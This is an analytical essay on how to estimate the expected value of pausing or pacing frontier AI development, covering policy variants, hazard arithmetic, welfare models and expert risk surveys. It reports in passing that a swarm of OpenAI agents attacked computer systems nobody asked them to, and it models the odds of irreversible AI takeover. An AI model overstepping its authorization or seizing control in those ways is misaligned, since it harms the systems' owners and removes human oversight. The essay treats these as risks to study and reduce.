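# Estimating the expected value of slowing AI development, and why the estimates are unreliable

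## What an estimate of an AI pause compares

An AI pause is a halt to improving the capabilities of frontier AI (the most advanced models at the time), either for a set period or until developers meet a stated condition. Supporters want to give safety research and governments time to catch up with the models. Opponents expect rivals to use the halt to get ahead, and any medical and economic benefits of AI to arrive later. Some people try to settle the argument by estimating the expected value of a pause. They list what could happen with and without one, assign each outcome a probability and a value, and compare the probability-weighted totals.

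In 2026 the argument reached national politics. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). President Donald Trump rejected the idea the same weekend. He wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins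 AI wins," according to RTTNews' *Trump Says AI Going To Be More Good Than Bad* (2026). Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy, Hsiao noted in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026), and European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

Since October, governments and companies have moved toward oversight and short delays. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief executive on November 30, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators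 inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

The best-known advocate of slowing AI opposes a pause. He is asking for pacing, which means slowing frontier progress by a rule without necessarily stopping it. An estimator who groups pauses and pacing together as "slowing AI" will mix the consequences of one policy with the probabilities of the other.

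### The policies that go by the name of a pause

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in August 2026, sets out four options for the US government. Only the first is a pause in the strict sense. The government would order companies to stop improving frontier models, including models they use only internally. One way to enforce the order is to make companies use all their computing capacity to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The rule has gaps because staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might produce training data in advance and save it for after the pause.

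The second option lets some research continue. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. They would publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. An auditor cannot easily tell safety research from capabilities research, but publication makes the rule enforceable because a company that used the safety share for capabilities research would pay for the research and give the findings to its competitors. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the effect is like spending about a tenth of the compute on capabilities research.

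Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training a set number of months earlier. The group's best guess for that number is nine. The rule has little effect while humans do most of the research, but a large effect once AI does, so someone who doubts that AI will soon accelerate its own development should expect the rule to have very little effect. That may make it easier to agree on.

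The fourth option is to cap the risk itself. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require each company to stay below a limit, for example 1 percent a month. A company with strong evidence of safety could continue advancing its AI. The AI Futures Project considers a good version of this the ideal, but concedes that the risk estimates would be judgments. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A 1 percent monthly limit is also very loose by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

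The group would introduce these options roughly in order, choosing one of the middle two. An estimator would need to estimate the value of each of the four separately. The full halt gives customers more capacity to run existing models but no new models. The nine-month lag still lets new models reach customers, perhaps before the developers may use them for their own research. The risk ceiling might delay nothing in a month when the assessors find little danger.

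Even the full halt is not a complete policy until it specifies whom it binds. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so a domestic rule can gain about a year, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. Axios' *First look* previewed the project's own international plan, in which the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that delays superintelligence until 2040. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might build AI first applies to a halt that binds only American companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party. One signatory of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement commented that the idea works only internationally, and that a bad implementation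 could make things worse.

The estimate also depends on when the slowdown starts. The AI Futures Project is confident that slowing hard would be good once what it calls the Automated Coder arrives. At that stage, a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that stage range from 2027 to 2030. Although they work together on the same forecasts, they disagree about whether to slow hard today. Some think it is clearly good in expectation, while others are neutral or think it is weakly good.

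Then there is the end. A six-month halt ends on its date whether or not the safety work has succeeded. A conditional halt ends when developers meet the condition, which could be never. Amodei's proposed law is of the conditional kind, since it would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. (Conditions like this can also serve as a method of deciding when nobody agrees on the probabilities.)

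### What would happen without a pause

The other half of the comparison is the baseline, which is what would happen without the pause. By late 2026 companies were already holding some work back, so the baseline is not full-speed development. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI reported that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with safety progress by January. Anthropic has also paused model launches. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a trial rule under which the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

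Even so, AI development in the baseline is fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI itself.

For example, suppose a law had stopped all frontier training for 26 weeks from November 2026. Anthropic would have held its next model back for six of those weeks anyway, so the law would have added 20 weeks of delay at that company. An estimator who assumed that the company would otherwise have continued at full speed would count 26 weeks of extra safety work and 26 weeks of lost progress, overstating both by nearly a third. These errors may not cancel out, because the first weeks of safety work may be worth more than the last. One company's delay is weak evidence about a general halt, but the baseline should still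 include it.

The baseline is also a forecast, with its own probabilities. Congress might pass some form of Amodei's law without any pause, or a serious accident might stop development. If an estimator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the government would impose the same halt at the same time anyway, the estimator should credit a decision to impose it now with only 70 percent of the halt's effects.

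### The difference between the two totals

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option with a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 60. For a pause, the estimator needs the difference between two such sums, which with some simplification comes to:

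EV(pause) − EV(baseline) = (ΔP − R) × L − B − E

- ΔP is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the pause would bring if rivals carried on as in the baseline. Catastrophe here means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI.
- R is the probability of catastrophe that rivals add by responding to the pause, for instance because a less careful developer takes the lead.
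- L is the value at stake, the gap between a future without catastrophe and a future with one.
- B is the loss from benefits that come late, such as a cure that arrives after some of the patients have died.
- E is the net economic loss to companies, investors, workers and customers. It is negative if the pause brings them a gain.

B and E matter only in futures without a catastrophe, so the estimator multiplies them by the chance of such a future before entering them in the formula. Rivals could also do harm that falls short of catastrophe, for example if an authoritarian government gained a lasting military advantage. Either R has to include an equivalent for that harm or the formula needs another term.

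As an invented example, suppose L is 100 units, the pause lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and rivals add 2 points back. Delayed benefits subtract 2 units and economic effects subtract 0.5. The pause then has a net benefit of (0.05 − 0.02) × 100 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 units. If rivals add back 3 points instead, the pause has a net loss of 0.5 units and the recommendation reverses, but nobody can measure the rivals' effect to within several percentage points.

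### From monthly risk to total risk

ΔP is a difference between two total probabilities, but regulators and forecasters often work with risk per month or per year. The link is the hazard: the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe during the period is

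P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. Simple addition would overstate the total, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once.

The AI Futures Project gives illustrative figures to which this calculation can be applied. At full speed, going from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. A US regime of risk ceilings could lower that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the country ahead of China. The group says this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three frontier companies. These figures are consistent if the period lasts 18 months, since three companies at 0.01 a month each give H = 0.54 and P = 42 percent.

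But the regime is meant to make that stretch last longer, and a monthly ceiling limits the total only if there is also a limit on the number of months. If the stretch takes 30 months and each company runs at 1 percent a month throughout, then H is 0.9 and P is 59 percent. The improvement on 75 percent shrinks from 33 points to 16. To hold the total at 40 percent over 30 months, each company would have to stay under about 0.6 percent a month.

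Extra months add risk in this way only if some of the hazard is state hazard, which comes from having models of a given capability in use and accumulates over time. For example, criminals who could misuse a model this month could also misuse it next month. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable model, whose behavior its developers have not seen before. If all the danger in the example above were step hazard, spreading the same steps over 30 months would add no risk.

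A pause stops the steps while the state hazard continues. Suppose developers have four more steps to take, each with a hazard of 0.03, and the models already in use carry a state hazard of 0.002 a month. A 12-month pause adds 0.024 of state hazard. If developers then take the four steps as they would have before, the pause only postpones the 0.12 of step hazard, and total risk rises. The pause lowers total risk only if the year's safety work cuts the hazard of the later steps by more than a fifth. A permanent halt removes the step hazard, but the state hazard continues.

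### A calculation with a 66-year pause

One defender of PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for a halt, has argued that the basic calculation favors a pause so heavily that the usual objections cannot change the result. He compares reaching superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans in every respect, by 2034 with reaching it in 2100. He measures both against a future in which AI never passes the human level. He values a good outcome by 2034 at 10²⁶ dollars, the combined output of a trillion present-day Earths. A bad outcome costs 10¹⁸ dollars, for a trillion future lives at a million dollars each. Waiting until 2100 forgoes 10²⁴ dollars, because people meanwhile die and suffer from things that AI could have prevented.

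He puts the chance of a good outcome at 50 percent by 2034 and at 70 percent by 2100, after decades of safety research. The two totals are:

2034: 0.5 × 10²⁶ − 0.5 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5.0 × 10²⁵ dollars

2100: 0.7 × (10²⁶ − 10²⁴) − 0.3 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵ dollars

Waiting wins by a wide margin, and he doubts that any reasonable choice of numbers would reverse the result. For the dollar figures he has a point. The cost of delay is 1 percent of the prize, and it would have to reach about 29 percent before 2034 came out ahead. (Whether it could reach that depends on whose lives count.) The probabilities are much less forgiving. With the dollar figures fixed and the chance by 2034 held at 50 percent, the comparison turns on a very small change:

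| Chance of a good outcome by 2100 | Expected value, 2034 (10²⁵ dollars) | Expected value, 2100 (10²⁵ dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.00 | 6.93 |
| 51% | 5.00 | 5.05 |
| 50.5% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 4.95 |
| 45% | 5.00 | 4.46 |

Any gain above about half a percentage point favors waiting, and anything below it favors going ahead. The enormous dollar values don't settle the question, because they are nearly the same on both sides. The result depends on the assumption that a pause adds 20 points to the chance of success. The defender justifies it by saying that anyone who thinks more time helps safety research can add 20 points or more to whatever chance they gave for 2034. But people who oppose a pause mostly dispute that step. They may think that developers outside the agreement would reach superintelligence first and with less care, or that the research would have too little to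 work on. Amodei raises the second objection to the 2023 calls for a pause. In his view, the models were then so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

The zero point also depends on the assumption that civilization survives until 2100 without superintelligence. If some other disaster could permanently end civilization before then, its probability over the 66 years would have to exceed 28 percent to reverse the answer with the full gain of 20 points. With a gain of 5 points, about 8 percent is enough, which by the hazard formula is a little over a tenth of a percent a year.

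The calculation assumes a 66-year halt that everyone obeys, which almost nobody in government or industry is proposing. A domestic American rule might delay development by one year. Spread evenly over 66 years, a 20-point reduction in risk is 0.3 of a point per year, so a one-year halt would gain nothing if it provoked rivals into adding 0.3 of a point of risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, a domestic regime of similar scope lowers the risk by 35 points, partly because the project expects risk ceilings to push companies toward safer methods. Both figures are assumptions by people who favor slowing down, and the second is more than a hundred times the first.

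## Deciding whose gains and losses count

The PauseAI defender put the loss from waiting from 2034 to 2100 at 1 percent of the value of a good outcome. That figure is plausible if everyone who might ever live counts, because nearly all of them would live after 2100, but it is far too low if only people alive today count. At a death rate of one in forty a year, about 81 percent of those who reach 2034 would be dead by 2100, so waiting would lose about 81 percent of the value. The defender's answer reverses at a loss of 29 percent, so someone who counts only people alive today could accept all his probabilities and still reject the 66-year pause.

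On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count, while on the impersonal view possible future generations count as well. An estimator has to choose between these views, or give each some weight, before using any forecast of AI risk, and also has to decide what a longer or richer life is worth. These choices alone can move the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 97 percent to well under 1 percent.

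### The risk that people alive today might accept

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) develops the person-affecting view. Without superintelligence, people would still die, most of them within a few decades. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

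His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years to live on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, new medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. A person with a constant annual risk m lives another 1/m years on average, and 1/0.0007 is about 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when

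(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years of life gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise have. By this calculation, a 97 percent chance of extinction is just acceptable.

The general form uses the annual risk of death before and after a successful launch, m0 and m1, and the quality of a year of life before and after, q0 and q1:

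x < 1 − q0m1/(q1m0)

If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because aging itself proved hard to treat, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. Making each year after success twice as good would raise that limit to 67 percent, but it would raise the 97 percent limit for a life expectancy of 1,400 years only to about 99 percent. The limit therefore depends mostly on how much medicine extends life. It can stay high even when the medicine is in doubt, because the longer lifespan dominates the average. Someone who thinks 60 years and 1,400 years equally likely should average the two, which gives 730 years and a limit of about 95 percent.

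In this formula, x covers only death. Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, since it might not kill everyone. An estimator who also counts a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe cannot compare their probability of catastrophe with the 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit also depends on giving a year of life in the thirty-third century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about later years simply because they are later, and economists represent this with a discount rate ρ. This rate should exclude the chance of dying in the meantime, which the model already counts. Discounting reduces an average lifespan of 1/m years to 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. At 3 percent a year, a lifespan of 40 years becomes 18 discounted years and one of 1,400 becomes 33, which lowers the limit from 97 percent to 44 percent. At 5 percent,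 the limit falls to 32 percent. But even 3 percent is a high rate for one's own life, since it makes a year of life a century from now count for about a twentieth of a year today.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. To allow for this, Bostrom raises the number of years to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Without discounting, this lowers the limit only to about 93 percent.

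### When the prize is economic growth

Economists have mostly asked what risk people should take for faster growth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a society that can switch on an AI and later switch it off. While the AI runs, the economy grows by 10 percent a year, and each year the AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. One more year adds about 10 percent to consumption and a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so the trade is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. In general, the AI should run until that value reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones uses a starting value of about six years of consumption, based on American surveys. For simplicity, he assumes that the society takes all the risk and collects all the growth at the start.

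As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. How fast this happens depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar brings half as much benefit as before if θ is 1, and a quarter as much if θ is 2. If θ is above 1, utility, the economists' measure of benefit, has a ceiling that no amount of wealth can lift it over. The model then gives:

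| θ | Consumption when the AI should stop | Years of running | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

Every row uses the same growth rate and annual risk. If the risk were 2 percent a year, growth divided by risk would be five, which is already below six, so the society should never switch the AI on, whatever its θ.

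*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers a single irreversible choice by a planner acting for humanity as a whole. The planner can have growth of 1.75 percent a year, or allow an AI takeover that either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, the largest extinction risk the planner accepts depends on θ, which measures dislike of uneven consumption. That risk is 45 percent if θ is 1, 0.28 percent if θ is 1.5, and 0.00115 percent if θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic because it lies within the range economists estimate from individuals' behavior, but they warn that a person's dislike of uneven consumption may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should take.

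Because this planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, they would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided the deaths came at least 196 years from now. Everything after year 196 carries only 0.28 percent of the total weight, so certain extinction then is about as bad as a 0.28 percent chance of extinction today. An estimator who wants future generations to count for much cannot use that rate.

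The 0.28 percent also depends on the planner's choice to measure consumption in multiples of bare subsistence. The published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts average American consumption at about $56,000 in 2023, which would make subsistence little more than a dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, people that far above subsistence already have 99.5 percent of the highest possible utility, so growth can add almost nothing, and even infinite wealth could not justify a risk above about 0.36 percent.

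The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. If the planner instead valued a year of life at six years of consumption, as in Jones's 2024 model, and kept θ, the discount rate and both growth rates the same, the acceptable risk would rise from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. So even if θ = 1.5 is realistic, the 0.28 percent figure may not be.

### What separates 0.28 percent from 97

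The two calculations have the same form. If death counts as zero, V0 is the value of going on without superintelligence and V1 the value of a successful launch, then the acceptable risk is

x < 1 − V0/V1

For Bostrom, V1 is 35 times V0. For Growiec and Prettner it is 1.0028 times V0. Changing their assumptions one at a time shows where the gap comes from (the last two rows use θ = 1.5):

| What success brings | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
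|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | none | 97% |
| Life expectancy of 60 years | none | 33% |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
| Life expectancy of 60 years | 3% | 15% |
| 30% growth, a year of life worth 6 years of consumption | 3% | 16% |
| 30% growth, a year of life worth 430 years of consumption | 3% | 0.28% |

Longer life explains most of the gap, and restricting the count to existing people explains almost none of it. If the planner in the last row cared only about people alive now, and one in forty of them died each year whether or not the AI succeeded, the limit would be 0.27 percent. If those same people had Bostrom's lifespans after a success, the limit would be about 44 percent. People whose lives are already nearly as good as they can be in any single year can still gain a great deal from having more years.

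The planner misses this gain because each generation replaces the last, so one person's death at 80 does not change the total. Growiec and Prettner accept that lower mortality would favor the gamble under any parameters, but add that AI might increase other dangers, for instance by designing deadly pathogens. The 2024 model gave a similar result, and its author was surprised that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality.

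Counting only existing people doesn't necessarily favor speed. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, and Jones points out that at this value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. He finds that in most of his scenarios a purely selfish society should spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk. Future generations enter his model as a separate term, which he sets to zero in the main case. By the same measure, a pause that lowered the risk of death by five percentage points would be worth $500,000 to each American, minus the value of the longer lives that some people would miss because of the delay.

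### The deaths that a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so about 310 million would die during a five-year pause. That number is an upper limit on the deaths the pause would cause, and is probably well above the true figure. The pause could cause that many only if it delayed superintelligence by five years, superintelligence went well, and its treatments reached people who could still benefit. Bostrom himself expects AI just short of that level to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new medicines need clinical trials and then take years to spread. Existing models could also keep helping with medical research during a halt in frontier training.

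Suppose that the launch has an 85 percent chance of going well after the pause, and that the new medicine would have prevented half of the 62 million deaths in each year of delay. A year's delay then results in about 26 million additional expected deaths. The one-half share is a guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the medicine would have prevented every death.

Medical progress made without superintelligence would further reduce the expected deaths from delay. If people became confident that such progress would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, then, on Bostrom's figures, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now.

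### A five-year pause on both views

Suppose that a launch today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and that a five-year pause would cut it to 15 percent. In Bostrom's model, existing people meanwhile die at 1/40 a year, so 88 percent of them live to see the launch. The share who reach a successful launch is

Without the pause: 0.80

With the pause: 0.88 × 0.85 ≈ 0.75

On the person-affecting view, the pause is a mistake. In the formula for comparing a pause with the baseline, ignoring rivals and the economy, the gain in safety is 0.05 × 1,400 = 70 years of life per person. Delaying the benefits loses about 135 years per person, after counting the years people live during the pause, so the net loss is about 65 years.

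On the impersonal view, the pause is clearly right. The people who die during it are a tiny part of everyone who might ever live, so the decision depends on humanity's chance of survival, which the pause raises from 80 to 85 percent. The two views lead to different conclusions from the same forecasts.

However, the person-affecting answer depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A constant rate of 1/40 a year matches people's average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many deaths early, because most people die in old age. Applied to about eight billion people, it implies around 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. At the actual rate, about 4 percent of existing people would die in five years. Then 0.96 × 0.85 ≈ 0.82 of them would reach a successful launch, and the pause would be better on the person-affecting view too, by about 30 years of life per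 person. The constant rate matters less over many decades, when most people now alive will die in either case. For pauses of a few years, it can change whether pausing is better, and it probably also shortens the waiting times that Bostrom recommends.

Even among existing people, interests differ. In this example the pause benefits anyone whose annual risk of death is below about 1.2 percent, which in rich countries most people pass in their sixties:

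| Annual risk of death | Chance of reaching a successful launch, no pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old) | 80% | 85% |
| 1.2% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% (a frail or seriously ill person) | 80% | 52% |

A majority of people now alive would gain from this pause, while a minority would lose a great deal. Bostrom notes this kind of conflict and argues that giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The opposite follows if a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years, since the young then have the strongest claim to caution. Bostrom rejects this view, partly on the grounds that people today may want fewer years in old age only because those years tend to bring illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to prevent.

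Discounting can also make a pause look better or worse, depending on how good life after a successful launch would be. With Bostrom's death rate and no discounting, the pause lowers expected years of life by about 6 percent. A 3 percent discount rate reduces the loss to about 2.5 percent because the long life after a launch counts for less. At rates above roughly 5.5 percent, the pause becomes a net gain. But if each year after a successful launch were ten times as good as a year now, the same 3 percent rate would raise the loss from 6 percent to about 18 percent, because impatient people would mind waiting for the better life.

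### Counting future generations

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the best-known statement of the impersonal case, showed that even very long delays in technology can be best on this view if they lower existential risk, as he recalls in the 2026 paper. As a rough illustration, suppose that a civilization that survives the arrival of superintelligence lasts a billion years, and that each year has the same value. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total, while reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point preserves a hundredth of it, which would be worth a delay of ten million years.

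*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more, which would outweigh the 62 million deaths during a one-year pause. On the impersonal view, then, an estimator can nearly ignore delayed medical benefits but has to get the change in risk right, including its sign. In the five-year example, the answer would reverse if the chance of some other disaster ending civilization during the pause were more than about 6 percent.

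The break-even point is also about 6 percent on the person-affecting view, but there it is the share of existing people who die during the pause. Ordinary mortality can reach 6 percent in a few years. Few people would put the chance of human extinction from other causes anywhere near that high over the same period, so much longer pauses can be justified on the impersonal view.

### Objections to counting only the living

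In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who names Bostrom among the writers who most influenced his thinking about AI, objects to the restriction to existing people. He argues that the calculation measures people's well-being rather than what they want. He and many other people alive now want future generations to exist and flourish. A count of their own remaining years leaves that wish out, even though it belongs to existing people.

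He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the calculated risks. He guesses that they would refuse even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people do take small risks of death for much smaller rewards whenever they drive. But if he is right, the person-affecting case has a problem, because an estimator who uses the 97 percent has to claim to know better than people themselves what is good for them.

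Haggstrom's other complaint is that Bostrom's paper covers when a launch would benefit people but not whether they consented to it. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for that of a solid majority of the world's population. No estimate of benefits can meet that condition by itself. But a pause would also be imposed on people who did not choose it, including dying patients who would gladly take the risk of a launch. Haggstrom could answer that letting an illness run its course differs from exposing eight billion people to a new danger, and most medical ethics would support him.

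Another objection comes from a footnote in which Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, as well as the chance that everyone does. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years a person, against 40 without the launch, so the launch would pass the test. Hardly anyone would think it permissible to kill nearly eight billion people for that. If nobody knows in advance who will survive, each person faces the same odds as in a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, so average life expectancy is the same in both cases.

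Adding future generations doesn't remove the problem, because the certain killing ranks higher on the impersonal view. About 240 million people would survive and could rebuild, whereas the original gamble carries a 97 percent chance that nobody survives. To rule out the certain killing, an estimator needs a principle that neither sum includes, such as a rule against killing some people to benefit others, or a requirement of consent.

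Bostrom defends the person-affecting calculation as one perspective among several, and at most part of a fuller ethics. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work and says that the discussion "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations." Haggstrom calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He worries that policymakers will remember the bold one. He is objecting to how people will use the paper, not to its arithmetic. But the paper concludes with practical advice, to move quickly toward advanced AI and be ready to slow down near the end, and bases that advice on the person-affecting perspective alone.

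An estimator who treats each view as one part of an ethics must also decide how much weight to give each part. In the five-year example with Bostrom's death rate, the pause is five percentage points worse than not pausing under the person-affecting view and five points better under the impersonal view. If the estimator weights the views equally and measures both in percentage points, the two results cancel out. If the estimator measures both in lives, the impersonal view outweighs the other under almost any weighting, because far more people could live in the future than are alive now.

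## Finding probabilities without past cases

The five-year example assumed that a pause would cut the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 15 percent. A real estimate needs evidence for both numbers, and there are no past cases to count because nobody has built superintelligence.

Some forecasters start from loosely similar events instead, and Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected sets of such events, called reference classes. AI fits many of them. If k of n earlier cases went badly, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for scarce data, puts the chance that the next one will at (k + 1)/(n + 2). If AI is the eleventh dangerous technology and the first ten did not end civilization, the rule gives 8 percent. If it is one more invention after a thousand harmless ones, the rule gives 0.1 percent. If it is the second arrival of a more intelligent kind of being, and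 the arrival of humans ended badly for their nearest relatives, the rule gives 67 percent. Because the answer depends so heavily on the choice of class, most estimators turn to people who have thought about AI in particular.

### Expert estimates of catastrophe

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asking some for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3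 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The median is usually reported, but an estimator who trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, which is the overall chance that results from picking a respondent at random and adopting that person's probability. The mean is 18.3 percent, nearly double the median. The median doesn't reflect how high the high answers go, and a quarter of researchers said 25 percent or more. The argument for the median is that some of those answers may be careless.

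Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on short-range questions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100. The estimate assumes that no earlier catastrophe prevents the development of AI that can plan and act strategically. Samotsvety (2022) combined 11 forecasts, which ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent, by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds. This method gives less weight to high answers than an ordinary average does. For example, it combines forecasts of 3 and 91.5 percent into 37 percent, while their average is 47 percent. The combined forecast was 14 percent among the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk, before they joined the group.

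The AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent covers only what it calls takeoff, the period that begins with the Automated Coder. The project gives the figure "for the sake of example," but Gan (2026) has since fitted a model to it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked its panel of experts in May and June 2026 about a different event again: AI killing more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put this at 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 percent if it is rapid. Side by side, the estimates have little in common:

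| Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% (median researcher, 2023 and 2024) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None stated | None stated |
| 25% (Samotsvety) | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100 | No earlier catastrophe stops advanced AI |
| 38% (Samotsvety) | Any existential catastrophe from AI | None stated | Human-level AI by 2070 |
| 2% and 10% (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 |
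| 75% (AI Futures Project) | Irreversible AI takeover | An 18-month takeoff | Full speed |

One person could hold several of these views at once. Someone who gives a one-in-three chance to a full-speed takeoff this century, a 75 percent chance of takeover if that takeoff happens and no chance of takeover otherwise has an overall risk of 25 percent. If they gave the takeoff a 13 percent chance instead, the overall risk would be about 10 percent. Averaging 10, 25 and 75 would therefore be meaningless. But differing definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since Samotsvety's members answered the same question and still gave almost every answer from "very unlikely" to "nearly certain."

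The survey question also leaves open what governments will do, which is a problem for anyone estimating the effect of a pause. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader commenting on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists already expect a ban or strict limits. Suppose a researcher answers 10 percent because she thinks there is an even chance of a serious slowdown, with a 4 percent risk if it happens and 16 percent if it does not. Anyone who treats her 10 percent as the risk without a slowdown will underestimate that risk by 6 points.

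Individuals' public statements usually leave this open too. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Only Williams's figure is explicitly about a world without a pause.

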